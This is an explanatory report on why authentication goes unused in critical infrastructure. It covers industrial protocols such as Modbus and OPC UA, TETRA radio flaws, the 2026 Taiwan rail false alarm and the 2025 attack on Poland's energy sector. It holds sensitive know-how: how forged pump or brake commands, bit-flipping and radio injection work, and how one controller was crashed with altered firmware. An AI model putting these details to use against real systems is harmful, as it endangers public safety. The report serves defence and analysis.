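# Why available security and authentication features often go unused in critical systems

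## What authentication does, and the steps between having it and using it

Authentication means checking that a person, device or message is what it claims to be. A cash machine does this when it asks for a PIN, as does a phone when it verifies that an update came from the manufacturer. Railways, water works, power grids and emergency radio networks need authentication because they move physical things in response to short electronic messages, which someone other than the operator may be able to send. Engineers have had workable methods for decades, but many of these systems run for years without authentication, often on equipment that already has it built in.

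*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies, estimates that most operational technology networks run without authentication or encryption. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Some modern protocols (the agreed formats in which devices exchange messages) have secure extensions, but operators often leave them disabled to simplify integration or keep older devices working. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, according to a CISA statement that the government-technology outlet MeriTalk quoted in February 2026.

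### One forged "stop"

Suppose a water company runs a pumping station from a control room twenty kilometres away. An operator clicks a button, the control-room computer sends the message "stop pump 3", and a controller at the station cuts the motor. An attacker who has got onto the network between the two sites could send the same message with the control room's address in the sender field. The controller would stop the pump if it checked only that the message had the right format.

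Traditional industrial protocols such as Modbus lack authentication because their designers expected them to run on isolated networks, as *Assessing the Security of OPC UA Deployments* (2020) explains. Radio systems can have the same weakness. Prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted a student over a false alarm that brought four high-speed trains to emergency stops, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026).

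The water company could have the control-room computer prove its identity once, when it connects to the pump controller. Engineers call this entity authentication, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as providing assurance about the identity of an entity interacting with a system (glossary entry *Entity authentication*). Or the controller could check every command for proof of where it came from, which is called message authentication. NIST's glossary describes the same thing under *Source authentication*, as assurance about the source of information. People use "authentication" for either, which causes a lot of confusion. The cryptographer Bart Preneel warns in a lecture, "Don't use the word authentication without defining it" (Preneel (2023), in *Entity authentication and key establishment*).

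Checking a party's identity when it connects does not protect the messages that follow. If a control room proves its identity to a controller at 8:00 but its later messages carry no proof of their own, an attacker with access to the line at 8:05 can insert "stop pump 3" into the open connection, and the controller cannot tell it from a real command. The attacker could also delete or alter genuine commands. Packt's *Message authentication versus entity authentication*, a textbook chapter, describes both this attack and impersonation, in which the attacker takes the legitimate party's place and sends whatever she likes. The identity check guards against impersonation, but each message must also be checked to guard against tampering after a legitimate party has connected.

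Message authentication alone shows that the control room wrote a command, but not when. An attacker can record a genuine "stop" command, including its proof, and resend it days later. Designers prevent this by putting a counter or a time inside the protected part of the message, so that the controller can reject old messages. Well-designed protocols also link message authentication to the check made at joining. The joining exchange produces a new secret key, which both ends use to protect every message until the connection closes.

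### Passwords, challenges and signatures

The simplest proof of identity is a shared password, a secret word that the control room sends and the controller also knows. Anyone who intercepts it can use it from then on, which is why the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* classifies fixed passwords as "weak authentication".

A challenge-response protocol lets a party show that it knows a secret without revealing it on the channel (Packt, *Challenge-response protocols*). The controller picks a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the control room. The control-room computer combines the number with a secret key and returns the result, which the controller checks. An eavesdropper learns the answer to one challenge, which is no use for the next. This authenticates a party at the start of a connection but does not by itself protect later commands.

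To authenticate its commands, the control room has to attach something to each one, such as a message authentication code, which is a short value computed from the message and a secret key that the control room and the controller share. The controller repeats the computation with its own copy of the key and compares the two values, as IEEE's *Message authentication* sets out. An attacker without the key has no practical way to produce a matching value for a command such as "stop pump 3".

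A digital signature does the same job with a pair of keys. The control room signs commands with a private key that it never shares, and every controller checks the signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret. Someone who breaks into a pumping station and steals a shared key can forge commands to every pump that uses it, but a stolen public key does not let them forge commands from the control room.

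Industrial engineers tend to call both methods signing, and the word covers both here. Many systems use both kinds of key. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) notes that secure communication often depends on public-key methods even where a shared key protects most of the data.

Authentication depends on keys, and somebody has to issue them, store them, renew them and withdraw them when a device goes missing. This work is called key management. With signatures, a controller also needs assurance that the public key in its memory belongs to the control room and not to an attacker. The usual solution is a public key infrastructure (PKI), which consists of authorities that issue certificates and procedures for renewing and cancelling them. Each certificate ties a public key to a named device or organisation for a limited period.

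### Why encryption does not replace either check

CISA distinguishes signing, which provides integrity and authentication, from encryption, which provides confidentiality by making a message unreadable to outsiders. An operator can sign messages without encrypting them. Many people assume that encryption also shows who sent a message. Many of the industrial operators CISA interviewed for a February 2026 report took secure communication to mean encrypting everything, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*.

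An attacker can forge an encrypted command without being able to read it. In counter mode, a common way of using the AES cipher, the sender combines each bit of the message, p, with one bit of a secret stream, k, to get c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The receiver recovers p by computing c ⊕ k. Suppose the protocol writes "run" as 1 and "stop" as 0. An attacker who does not know k can still flip c on the line. The controller then computes (c ⊕ 1) ⊕ k, which equals p ⊕ 1, so it decrypts "run" as "stop" without any error. *Using AES Counter Mode With IPsec ESP* (Housley, 2004), a specification for protecting internet traffic, calls this kind of forgery "trivial" and requires implementers to add an authentication function.

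Encryption also doesn't verify the identity of a device that is joining. Two devices can agree on a new encryption key without either proving its identity. If an attacker responds to the control room's connection request, the control room will have a confidential connection to the attacker.

People understandably confuse encryption with authentication because modern encryption schemes usually include a signing step. Operators still need to verify that their systems enforce the integrity check, according to CISA's report, as relayed by Help Net Security. Signing also works without encryption. If the control room signs "stop pump 3" and sends it unencrypted, an eavesdropper can read the command but cannot forge the next one.

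According to CISA's April 2026 guide, integrity and authentication are typically more critical than encryption in industrial settings, particularly where encryption could add delay or complexity to safety-critical systems. Encryption still matters for confidential material such as passwords and for traffic that crosses someone else's network.

### Six steps from a standard to a working check

Between the invention of a method and a pump that refuses a forged "stop", several different people have to act.

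1. Specified: a standards body writes the check into the published protocol, so that equipment from different makers can perform it in the same way.
2. Built in: a supplier implements the check in a product.
3. Bought: an operator buys that product, along with any licence the feature requires.
4. Enabled: somebody at the site switches the check on and gives the devices their keys.
5. Enforced: the operator sets the devices to refuse traffic that fails the check.
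6. Maintained: staff renew keys and certificates before they expire, cancel those of lost devices, and replace methods that have grown weak.

The attacker's "stop" succeeds if any of the six steps fails. Buying has the longest-lasting consequences, since industrial equipment stays in service for decades, and CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) advises operators on what to weigh when they choose products. But a purchase can leave the pump as exposed as before. OPC UA, a newer industrial protocol, was designed with security from the outset, as an analysis for Germany's federal information-security office attested, but it is still not secure by default. *Assessing the Security of OPC UA Deployments* describes the configuration as laborious and error-prone, and adds that several sets of setup instructions can themselves lead to insecure installations.

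It is harder to tell from outside whether authentication is enforced or only enabled. If the water company switches on signing but one old workstation cannot sign, the engineers might set the pump controller to accept both signed and unsigned commands. An inspector watching the line would see a valid signature on every message from the control room, but an attacker could still stop the pump by sending an unsigned command.

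Operators have reasons to run in this permissive way for a while. Once a controller enforces the check, a mistake with keys can block a real command. If nobody renews the control room's certificate before it expires, the controller may refuse a genuine "stop" in an emergency, which it would have accepted without the check. Help Net Security reports that operators told CISA they feared losing critical safety messages to expired certificates, and that some considered leaving expiry checks unenforced at first and tightening them as confidence grew.

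### Sixteen sites in a hundred

The share of protected sites shrinks at each step. Suppose a feature is in a standard and in products on the market. If 80 of 100 sites buy it, half of those enable it, and 40% of those enforce it, the protected share is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. Sixteen sites would reject the forged "stop" command, and 84 would not, though 64 of those 84 own equipment that could.

Four surveyors could visit these same sites, do honest work and publish quite different findings.

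| What the surveyor counts | Finding |
|---|---|
| Sites that own equipment with the feature | 80% |
| Sites that have enabled it | 40% |
| Sites that enforce it, among those that have enabled it | 40% |
| Sites that enforce it, among all sites | 16% |

The two 40% figures measure different things, and a reader who sees one without its denominator can easily mistake it for the other. Poor maintenance would lower the last figure further. If a quarter of the sixteen let their keys expire or copied one certificate onto every device, twelve would remain.

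The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of where effort would help most. With the other rates unchanged, protection would rise only from 16% to 20% if every site bought the feature. It would rise to 32% if every buyer enabled it instead, or to 40% if every site that enabled it also enforced it. These are upper limits for an invented case, and in practice the other rates would probably change, since a site that buys the feature only because it must is likely to be less willing to enable it.

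Published figures also refer to different steps. CISA's remark about two decades of secure protocols refers to writing standards. The agencies' statement that most industrial networks run without authentication is about use, and they give no percentage. *Missed Opportunities* (2022) cites earlier work that found more than 60,000 industrial deployments connected to the internet with nothing to restrict who controls them, but without a total, this count doesn't give a rate.

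*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) reports, from a scan of the whole internet, that 92% of the OPC UA systems it reached had deficient configurations. The scan covered only systems that use a protocol with built-in security and respond to strangers on the internet, and these may well be less carefully run than the rest. The 92% also combines failures at several steps, since disabled security, missing access control, outdated cryptography and reused certificates all count as deficient. It therefore doesn't show that 8% of industrial sites are protected, or that 92% have no authentication check at all.

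Some sites don't fit clearly into any of the categories. An operator can keep the old protocol and add a gateway at each site to sign and check traffic between sites, which engineers call wrapping. The forged "stop" command then fails if the attacker sends it from the line between the control room and the pumping station, but still works if sent from inside the station's own network. Whether the site counts as authenticated therefore depends on which part of the network the survey covers.

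### Four explanations for the gap

Researchers, officials and operators give four main explanations for why sites leave authentication unused. Some argue that nobody gains by adopting it first, because a signature is of little use until the equipment at the other end can check it. Others emphasize the work and expense of managing keys and certificates and training staff, along with the risk of downtime, all of which fall on the operator long after the purchase. A third group points to suppliers and standards bodies, who make the check optional, charge extra for it or ship it switched off. Others argue that leaving it off is often reasonable, because any particular site is rarely attacked and operators can buy much protection more cheaply by other means.

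## Authentication in radio networks

Anyone within range of a radio network can transmit on it, whereas an attacker has to reach a cable to forge a command on it. A radio receiver that doesn't check identities relies on strangers not knowing the right numbers. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan allegedly used such numbers to stop four high-speed trains.

The railway used TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio), a European radio standard for closed professional networks. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) lists users including police forces, prisons, emergency services, military operators, airports, harbours, pipelines, and electricity and water utilities. A spokesperson for the standards body ETSI told Computer Weekly that organisations in more than 120 countries run dedicated TETRA networks.

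### How a TETRA radio proves its identity

ETSI's *Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA); Voice plus Data (V+D); Part 7* (2019), the security part of the standard, describes how the network can authenticate a radio over the air and how a radio can authenticate the network. Both checks use challenge and response and depend on a 128-bit secret key, K. The operator loads K into the radio and keeps a copy on a central server, the authentication centre.

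1. The authentication centre picks a random number, the seed, and combines it with K to make a session key. It gives the base station the seed and the session key, but not K.
2. The base station picks a second random number, the challenge, and sends it to the radio together with the seed.
3. The radio combines its own copy of K with the seed, which gives it the same session key. It then combines the session key with the challenge to get a 32-bit response and some extra key material.
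4. The radio sends the response. The base station has done the same calculation, so it compares the two values and admits the radio if they match.

A radio without the long-term key K can only guess the response, with one chance in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) of being right. Base stations never hold K, so a thief who opens up a base station does not get the radios' long-term keys.

To authenticate the network, the radio sends a challenge, which the base station must answer using a session key. The authentication centre derives this key from K with a different function from the one used to authenticate the radio. Without this check, a radio cannot tell a real base station from an attacker's transmitter.

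The party that receives the first challenge decides whether to make authentication mutual by issuing its own. If the network starts, the radio can send a challenge with its response, and the network checks the response before answering. If the response is wrong, the exchange ends. If both sides pass, they combine the key material from the two directions into a single "derived cipher key", which encrypts that radio's traffic. After a one-way check, they do the same calculation with zeros in place of the missing key material.

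TETRA's authentication exchange has had at least one flaw. In 2023 Midnight Blue, the Dutch security consultancy where Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels work, published an analysis of TETRA's algorithms, which ETSI had kept secret. One of the flaws it reported let an attacker set the derived cipher key to zero. Computer Weekly described this flaw as low in severity, though an attacker could use it to intercept traffic from radios and to reach functions that should require authentication.

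An operator can run a standard-compliant TETRA network without using any of its security features. ETSI makes over-the-air encryption optional, and the standard sorts networks into three security classes by how they encrypt.

| Security class | Encryption over the air | Authentication of radios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Optional |
| 2 | A fixed key that many radios share | Optional |
| 3 | A key derived for each radio during authentication | Mandatory |

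Class 3 requires authentication because the network needs it to produce the encryption key. Class 2 gives weaker assurance. A radio that holds the shared key probably belongs to the fleet, but the key does not identify which radio is transmitting, and if one handset goes missing the operator has to replace the key in all the others. On a class 1 network without authentication, a radio can connect just by sending numbers that the network recognises.

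### Forged messages on an authenticated network

TETRA's authentication challenge verifies who is joining the network, but the protocol does not authenticate the messages they send afterwards. Midnight Blue reported this flaw in a second set of findings in August 2025, and it is now listed as CVE-2025-52944. The flaw lets an attacker inject voice and data of their choosing, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025).

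On a class 1 network, an attacker can therefore transmit using the number of a radio that has already passed the challenge, and the base station has nothing to check the message against.

Encryption makes the attack harder. Class 3 networks combine each message with a secret stream, much as in the counter-mode example above, so an attacker who does not know the stream cannot write a message from scratch. But the attacker can still flip bits in someone else's message, and Midnight Blue rated the lack of any authentication check on encrypted traffic a high-severity flaw.

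The stream also depends on the network time, which base stations broadcast without authentication. An attacker who poses as a base station can therefore manipulate a radio's clock to recover the stream for a particular moment. Once they know that stream, k, they can encrypt any message m as m ⊕ k, and the receiver will decrypt it to m. ETSI published a fix for this kind of recovery, but Midnight Blue found it ineffective in 2025.

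Often the attacker doesn't need to recover anything. Researchers quoted in SC Media's *TETRA communication protocol flaws detailed* found that "radios will accept and process unencrypted downlink traffic even on encrypted networks". Downlink traffic is what base stations send to radios. The handsets don't enforce the encryption that the network has enabled, so an attacker can send them unencrypted messages.

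Old equipment can weaken new equipment in a similar way. Some networks support several encryption algorithms so that different generations of radio can work together, and those algorithms share one network key. An ordinary computer can find the effective key of one such algorithm, TEA1, in minutes. If a network supports TEA1, an attacker can use this weakness to recover the shared key and inject traffic under the stronger algorithms.

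Some agencies add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message from one handset to another. But text messages encrypted this way have no protection against replay, so an attacker can record one and send it again "towards either humans or machines", according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*.

The harm depends on what the network carries. A police officer may question a strange voice on the channel, but a valve controller will carry out a forged command. The Hacker News reported that networks carrying data are particularly susceptible. In the programme of WHY2025 (2025), a Dutch hacker camp, Midnight Blue promised a live demonstration of packet injection against industrial control traffic, an attack that had until then been theoretical.

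Vendors, integrators and owners commonly assume that authenticating a radio when it joins the network guarantees the authenticity of each message, according to a summary of a later Midnight Blue analysis relayed in OffSeq's *A primer on TETRA mission-critical radio network authentication flaws* (2026). The summary adds that base stations don't require a radio to authenticate again when it moves from one tower to the next. In principle, then, an attacker could appear at a new tower under the identity of a radio that authenticated elsewhere.

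The TETRA standard contains no message check, so operators cannot turn one on. A water company that wants to send signed pump commands over TETRA has to sign them in the software that uses the radio link.

### The false alarm on Taiwan's high-speed railway

At 23:23 on 5 April 2026, Taiwan High Speed Rail's control centre received a General Alarm, TETRA's highest-priority signal, apparently from a handheld radio belonging to the company's maintenance department. Trains in the area made emergency stops. According to a company statement reported by Shan (2026) in *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail*, staff called the sender, who gave contradictory answers and then broke off contact. The company found that all its handsets were in place and working, and went to the police the next day.

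Police located the sender from the radio network's logs and then identified him on surveillance cameras, according to heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*. On 28 April they searched the home and workplace of a 23-year-old student and radio enthusiast. He said the radio had been in his pocket and he had pressed the button by accident. On 7 October prosecutors in Taoyuan indicted him and a 20-year-old friend. The prosecutors' account is the most detailed so far, but a court has yet to rule on the case.

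The prosecutors allege that the friend supplied a Motorola handset and network parameters, and that the student wrote the parameters into the handset with a laptop and a programming cable. According to UDN's *高鐵無線電系統遭入侵釀多班列車急煞 2駭客遭訴主嫌男大生求刑2年*, the student logged on to the network at Taoyuan station at 22:27, using a radio identity he had guessed from experience. Fifty-six minutes later, on a bus near Taichung station, he held down the alarm key for three seconds. The control centre's switching computer automatically forwarded the alarm to drivers near his position, and they applied the brakes by hand.

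Early reports differed on whether the alarm stopped three trains or four. It stopped three trains in service and one that was running empty, and 張 (2026), in *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年*, gives all four train numbers. The widely reported 48 minutes is the sum of the delays to those four trains. Thubron, in *A student halted multiple Taiwan bullet trains*, described the incident as a 48-minute stoppage, but the company said normal service resumed at 23:43, twenty minutes after the alarm.

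Reports also differ on the sender's location. Thubron wrote that he transmitted from his home in Taichung, but according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews, the signal was traced to a handset at Taichung station. The prosecutors' bus was close to the station, which may explain the second version.

### Keys or identifiers

The contents of the student's handset are more relevant to unused authentication. In the weeks after the incident, several outlets reported that the railway had not changed its radio parameters in 19 years, which would mean since the line opened in 2007. The Next Web took these to be cryptographic keys and relayed a claim that the student had cracked seven layers of verification. If this account were right, the railway would have been using its security features but not maintaining them.

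The indictment points to something simpler. It lists the MCC, the MNC and the GSSI. The MCC and MNC are numbers for the country and the network, which TETRA base stations broadcast so that radios can find the right system. The GSSI is the number of a talk group, a set of radios that hear one another. The student guessed the remaining item, the ISSI, which is the number of an individual radio. All four are identifiers, like telephone numbers, and knowing them does not prove who is calling.

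The prosecutors' list ends with a word that can mean "and so on", so it doesn't rule out a key. But they also allege that the student exploited the system's inability to tell whether a user was authorised, and they describe no code-breaking. The researcher Crystal Tu had reached a similar view in the spring. In Domino Theory's *Taiwan High Speed Rail Breach Reveals Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities*, she attributed the breach to weak device management and operational discipline, and thought the student had probably obtained configuration parameters without breaking any cryptography.

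If the parameters were identifiers, their age was a minor problem, because even if a railway changed its talk-group numbers every month, anyone with a cheap receiver could collect the new ones from an unencrypted network the same day. Going 19 years without a change would matter a great deal for a shared encryption key, which every lost or retired handset might expose.

The railway was very likely not enforcing TETRA's authentication challenge. A radio programmed only with identifiers has no authentication key (K), so it could not have answered. The roaming weakness might have let it connect anyway, but the student used an ordinary commercial handset and logged on normally at a station.

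It is less certain whether the railway had bought the feature and left it off, because the indictment does not cover what the railway's base stations and handsets could do. ETSI's standard already included the challenge when the line opened, so the gap came after the specification step. By early September, five months after the alarm, the company had added an encrypted identity check. That speed suggests that much of the equipment could already perform one, though the company may also have bought new software or licences.

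After an inspection, the transport ministry's Railway Bureau demanded improvements in how the company monitored radio traffic, updated identification codes and managed radio equipment. The bureau confirmed that the company had completed the work, according to SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵:已改善*. The company had updated the encryption settings for its TETRA identities, added detection of radios that register in unexpected places, and introduced the encrypted identity check.

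The changes to the identity settings may involve a mechanism in the standard that encrypts identity numbers over the air, which would stop a listener from collecting them. Monitoring for odd registrations could have flagged a maintenance radio that logged on at Taoyuan and reappeared near Taichung within the hour, though an alert might not have reached anyone before the drivers braked. The identity check should stop a cloned handset from logging on, provided the network refuses every radio that fails it, but it would not add the message authentication that TETRA lacks.

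The prosecutors are seeking two years in prison for the student under the Railway Act for exploiting a vulnerability in a core railway system. They accuse the friend of aiding an intrusion. They believe the student acted only out of curiosity about radio technology.

### How often other networks use their checks

Taiwan's railway is one case, and it came to light because somebody abused the network. Few people have measured how many operators turn on radio authentication, and the evidence is patchy.

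Dejan Ornig, a student, found that police radios on Slovenia's TETRA network were running without authentication although official documents indicated otherwise, according to *Student Arrested in Taiwan for using SDR and Handheld Radios* on the hobbyist site RTL-SDR. A survey based on the police force's documents would have counted those radios as protected.

Most American police forces that have gone digital use a different standard, Project 25 (P25). Its link-layer authentication works much like TETRA's challenge: each radio uses its own secret key to answer a random number from the network. The feature is optional, and without it the system recognises a radio by its unit number, which an attacker can copy into another handset. The best-known field study of P25 used intercepted radio traffic to measure how often US federal agents failed to encrypt, but no comparable count seems to exist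 for authentication.

Mobile phone standards, by contrast, leave the operator much less choice. Every 4G or 5G phone and its network authenticate each other through a challenge and response that uses a key stored in the SIM card. They must then protect the integrity of signalling messages, which set up and manage connections, with a narrow exception for emergency calls.

In 2019 Merlin Chlosta and colleagues tested the security settings of twelve 4G networks in five European countries and found four misconfigured. Three of these did not enforce integrity protection and encryption, although the standard requires integrity protection and every phone supports it. An attacker could therefore impersonate a subscriber to the network, and the team demonstrated this on a live network by obtaining an internet connection at the victim's expense. The sample is small, and the operators may have corrected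 their settings since.

The data that a phone user sends and receives has less protection. 4G was designed to encrypt this data but not to authenticate it. In 2018 David Rupprecht and colleagues showed that an attacker could therefore flip bits in encrypted packets to redirect a phone's request for a website to the attacker's own server. The first 5G security specification, published the same year, included integrity protection for user data. Phones and base stations must support it, but operators may choose whether to use it, just as TETRA operators on class 1 and class 2 networks may choose whether to authenticate radios.

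### Links that never had a check

Some radio systems accept forged commands because their designs include no way to check who sent them. In August 2023, unknown transmitters stopped about twenty trains in north-western Poland. Polish trains carried an analogue radio system with an emergency function, radio-stop, that braked a train automatically when it received a certain sequence of tones. The tones were the same for everyone and contained no secret, so anyone with a suitable transmitter and a recording of them, or a published description of the system, could stop a train within range.

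American freight trains have a comparable weakness. A device on the last wagon reports brake-line pressure to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes from the rear on command from the locomotive. The brake command carries no authentication, as *Student Arrested in Taiwan for using SDR and Handheld Radios* noted. CISA published the flaw in July 2025 as CVE-2025-1727, although the researcher Neil Smith had reported it to the authorities in 2012.

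The American link attaches a short checksum to each packet so that the receiver can detect when interference has garbled it. The sender computes the checksum from the message alone. A message authentication code is a similar short value, but computing it also requires a secret key. Without that requirement, an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a forged brake command as easily as the locomotive can for a real one.

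In both the Polish and Taiwanese incidents, someone sent a false emergency signal and drivers or trains responded as they should. But no Polish railway manager could have prevented the stops by changing a setting or renewing a key. Systems like Poland's fail at the first of the six steps, so they help little in explaining why operators leave working features off. Counting them together with class 1 TETRA networks as "unauthenticated" would overstate how much protection operators are declining to use.

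Repairs also take longer when a system has no authentication feature to switch on. The American railways have to agree on a new protocol and then fit it to locomotives and end-of-train devices across the continent, and they planned to begin only in 2026. Locomotives and wagons from different companies routinely run together, so the new equipment will probably have to work with the old for years. During that time, any device that still obeys the old brake command will remain vulnerable to forged commands, even if it also supports the new one.

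## Authentication in industrial control systems

Operators of factories, power grids and waterworks are better placed than the American railways because most of their protocols now have a published secure version. But researchers who scan the internet for control equipment rarely find those versions in use.

### Twelve bytes to stop a pump

Modbus, an industrial control protocol from 1979, has no field in its standard messages for authenticating the sender. On a TCP/IP network, a command to stop a pump takes twelve bytes. The first seven include a transaction number, the message's length and the number of the target device. The eighth is a function code, in this case 5, which means "switch one output". The next two give the number of the output that feeds the pump, and the last two specify on or off. The controller checks that the output exists, switches it and returns the same twelve bytes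 as confirmation.

A Modbus message has no field that proves who sent it. A Modbus controller accepts connections on port 502, a numbered network channel, and will normally obey any machine that can reach it, so an attacker inside the network does not have to fake the control room's address. If the attacker stops a pump, the controller sends its confirmation to the attacker, and the control room learns of the stop when it next reads the pump's status.

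The Modbus Organization, the trade body that maintains the protocol, announced a secure version on 29 October 2018 in *Modbus Security* (2018). The twelve bytes are unchanged but now travel inside TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. Schneider Electric's *Modbus Security* (2018) describes the main additions.

1. The control-room computer connects to port 802 instead of 502. It and the controller present certificates, and either can break off if the other's certificate fails the check.
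2. TLS then authenticates every message, so the controller can detect a command that someone has altered, inserted or replayed.
3. The controller reads the sender's role from an extra field in its certificate and decides whether that role may give the order. A wall display might have permission to read the pump's speed but not to stop it.

A supplier can keep most of its existing Modbus software because the message format hasn't changed. But each device needs its own private key, a certificate and enough computing power to run TLS. The operator also has to close port 502, or the controller will still accept unauthenticated commands there.

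Modbus Security does not cover older equipment that sends Modbus over serial cables. Engineers proposed a way to protect those links only in December 2025, in the IETF draft *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* (2025). The IETF develops internet standards, and anyone may submit a draft to it.

### Secure versions by date

Other protocols got secure versions earlier. Most of the dates below come from *Missed Opportunities*.

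| Year | Secure version | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | OPC UA, with security in the original design | Factories and plant-wide data exchange |
| 2012 | DNP3 Secure Authentication, version 5 | Electricity and water utilities |
| 2014 | DNP3 and IEC 104 over TLS | Electricity grids |
| 2015 | CIP Security, for EtherNet/IP | Factory automation |
| 2018 | Modbus Security | General industrial control |

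The OPC UA date is that of the first specifications. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* dates the protocol's release to 2008.

DNP3 Secure Authentication, which the IEEE included in its 2012 edition of the DNP3 standard, signs commands without encrypting them. When a control centre sends a critical order, such as one to open a circuit breaker, the substation can reply with a challenge. The substation then acts only after the control centre returns a message authentication code computed from the challenge, the order and a session key.

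EtherNet/IP is a protocol from the manufacturer Allen-Bradley (now part of Rockwell Automation). CIP Security wraps EtherNet/IP messages in TLS or a closely related protocol. *CIP Security Phase 1* (2015), a conference paper that introduced it, notes that a plain EtherNet/IP device has no way to check whether a message's sender is trusted.

Suppliers offer some of these features. In a slide presentation, Hitachi Energy (2026), which makes grid equipment, listed secure DNP3 and secure IEC 104 among its protections. Schneider Electric expected the first products with Modbus Security by 2020.

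### Scanning for the secure versions

*Missed Opportunities*, by Markus Dahlmanns and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University, looked for secure versions of the protocols in use. In 2021 they scanned about 3.7 billion internet addresses for ten protocols, trying both the ordinary and the secure port. They counted a device only if it gave a valid reply in the protocol being tested.

| Protocol | Devices offering the plain version | Devices offering the TLS version |
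|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 30,083 | 0 |
| IEC 104 | 4,484 | 1 |
| EtherNet/IP | 1,613 | 111 |
| DNP3 | 503 | 5 |

The team judged that the IEC 104 device and three of the five DNP3 devices were test installations. All 111 secure EtherNet/IP devices ran the same Rockwell software, and all refused weak ciphers, probably because the manufacturer had set them up that way.

Of the 967,551 devices in the study, 6.5% used TLS, but nearly all of those were message brokers that also serve consumer gadgets. Among the traditional industrial protocols, the rate was 0.4%.

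The method could have missed some protected devices. The team searched only for TLS, so it would have counted a substation using DNP3 Secure Authentication as unprotected. It would also have missed servers that required a trusted client certificate, because the researchers could present only one they had made themselves. None of the certificates from servers that rejected them suggested industrial use, so the scan probably did not miss many well-defended Modbus controllers this way. The scan could not reach sites on private networks.

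Of 29,646 servers on these ports that requested a certificate, 7,445 did not check it and accepted one the researchers had made themselves. An attacker could also have used a home-made certificate on any of these 7,445 servers, though not all of them were industrial.

Later counts of exposed devices provide little evidence about the adoption of authentication. In *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices*, Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues (2024) found 28,787 Modbus and 668 DNP3 services in December 2023 and classed every one as vulnerable, but they scanned only the ordinary ports, where they would expect to find the unprotected versions of these protocols.

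### OPC UA, where security is built in

OPC UA is a better test of whether operators use the security features they have bought, because every version of the standard has included security. A server offers a list of options, each with the mode None, Sign, or SignAndEncrypt, and the connecting computer picks one. If the list includes None, an attacker can choose it and connect without signing. The server may still ask for a user login, which is a separate setting.

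The Aachen group scanned the internet for OPC UA servers every week from February to August 2020. The last scan found 1,114 servers, not counting directory servers, which only list the addresses of others. Of these, 270 offered only the mode None. Another 280 offered signing, but only with methods that the standard had deprecated in 2017. Of the 564 that supported a currently recommended method, only 16 refused anything weaker.

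Half of the servers offered anonymous access, and 44% let the researchers in without a login. The researchers linked 295 of those to production equipment. A third of the open servers allowed anonymous visitors to change more than a tenth of their stored values, which on one server included a setting for a fill level. The researchers did not change anything, and none of the function names they saw suggested that calling the function would directly move a machine. The owners of 71 open servers had required secure connections but still allowed access without a login.

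The team also found one certificate on 385 devices in 24 networks. The devices presumably share a private key too, so stealing it from one would expose them all. When the researchers told the manufacturer in April 2020, it replied that distributors and operators did not read or understand the manual, which warns against this practice. The manufacturer sent security advice to all its customers in June. Three months later, nothing had changed at the affected sites. Between February and August, the number of this manufacturer's devices with a shared certificate grew from 263 to 387.

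The closest thing to a repeat is Pinto's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot*, which covers June 2024 to June 2025 and reports on 14,220 devices that the security-ratings company Bitsight found in 99 countries.

| | Aachen group, August 2020 | Bitsight, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers counted | 1,114 | 14,220 |
| Offer only the None mode | 24% | 29% of the 11,206 that listed their modes |
| Let anonymous users in | 44% | 52% |

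The Aachen figures come from a single week's scan and the Bitsight figures from everything seen in a year, so the larger total does not show twelvefold growth. Pinto also warns that many of the roughly 800 devices running two open-source libraries may be research set-ups or honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up for attackers. Still, neither figure suggests any improvement over five years.

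Pinto's summary adds that 80% of devices transmit data in plaintext, but the underlying finding is only that 80% of the devices that listed their modes support the mode "None". Many of these devices also support signing, and their regular users may well be using it.

Counts like these also depend on who is scanning. After an incident at a small British energy generator, the security company Flare pulled 113,269 records from three scanning platforms for *427 or 4 Devices?* and concluded that such numbers do not describe one measurable population.

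A correctly configured OPC UA server can still be vulnerable if the standard has flaws. Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer (2025), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA*, used mathematical models to look for attacks that the protocol's rules permit, and found several new ones. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, acknowledged the attacks and is putting most of the proposed fixes into its next version, which operators will then have to install.

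### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a heat-and-power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, published its findings a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

Each farm's firewall was also its gateway for remote logins. Anyone on the internet could reach the login page, which required a password but no second factor. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs, so it does not know exactly how the attackers entered. Some of the firewalls had previously had known vulnerabilities, and companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. By the day of the attack, the attackers had administrator rights.

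At most of the affected farms, the attackers then targeted Hitachi RTU560 controllers, which pass measurements and commands between a farm's substation and the grid operator. The controllers still had their factory passwords. The attackers logged in to an account named "Default", which had permission to replace the firmware, the software built into the device. They uploaded a version with 240 bytes overwritten at the point where the program starts. An invalid instruction made the processor crash, restart and crash again.

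The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

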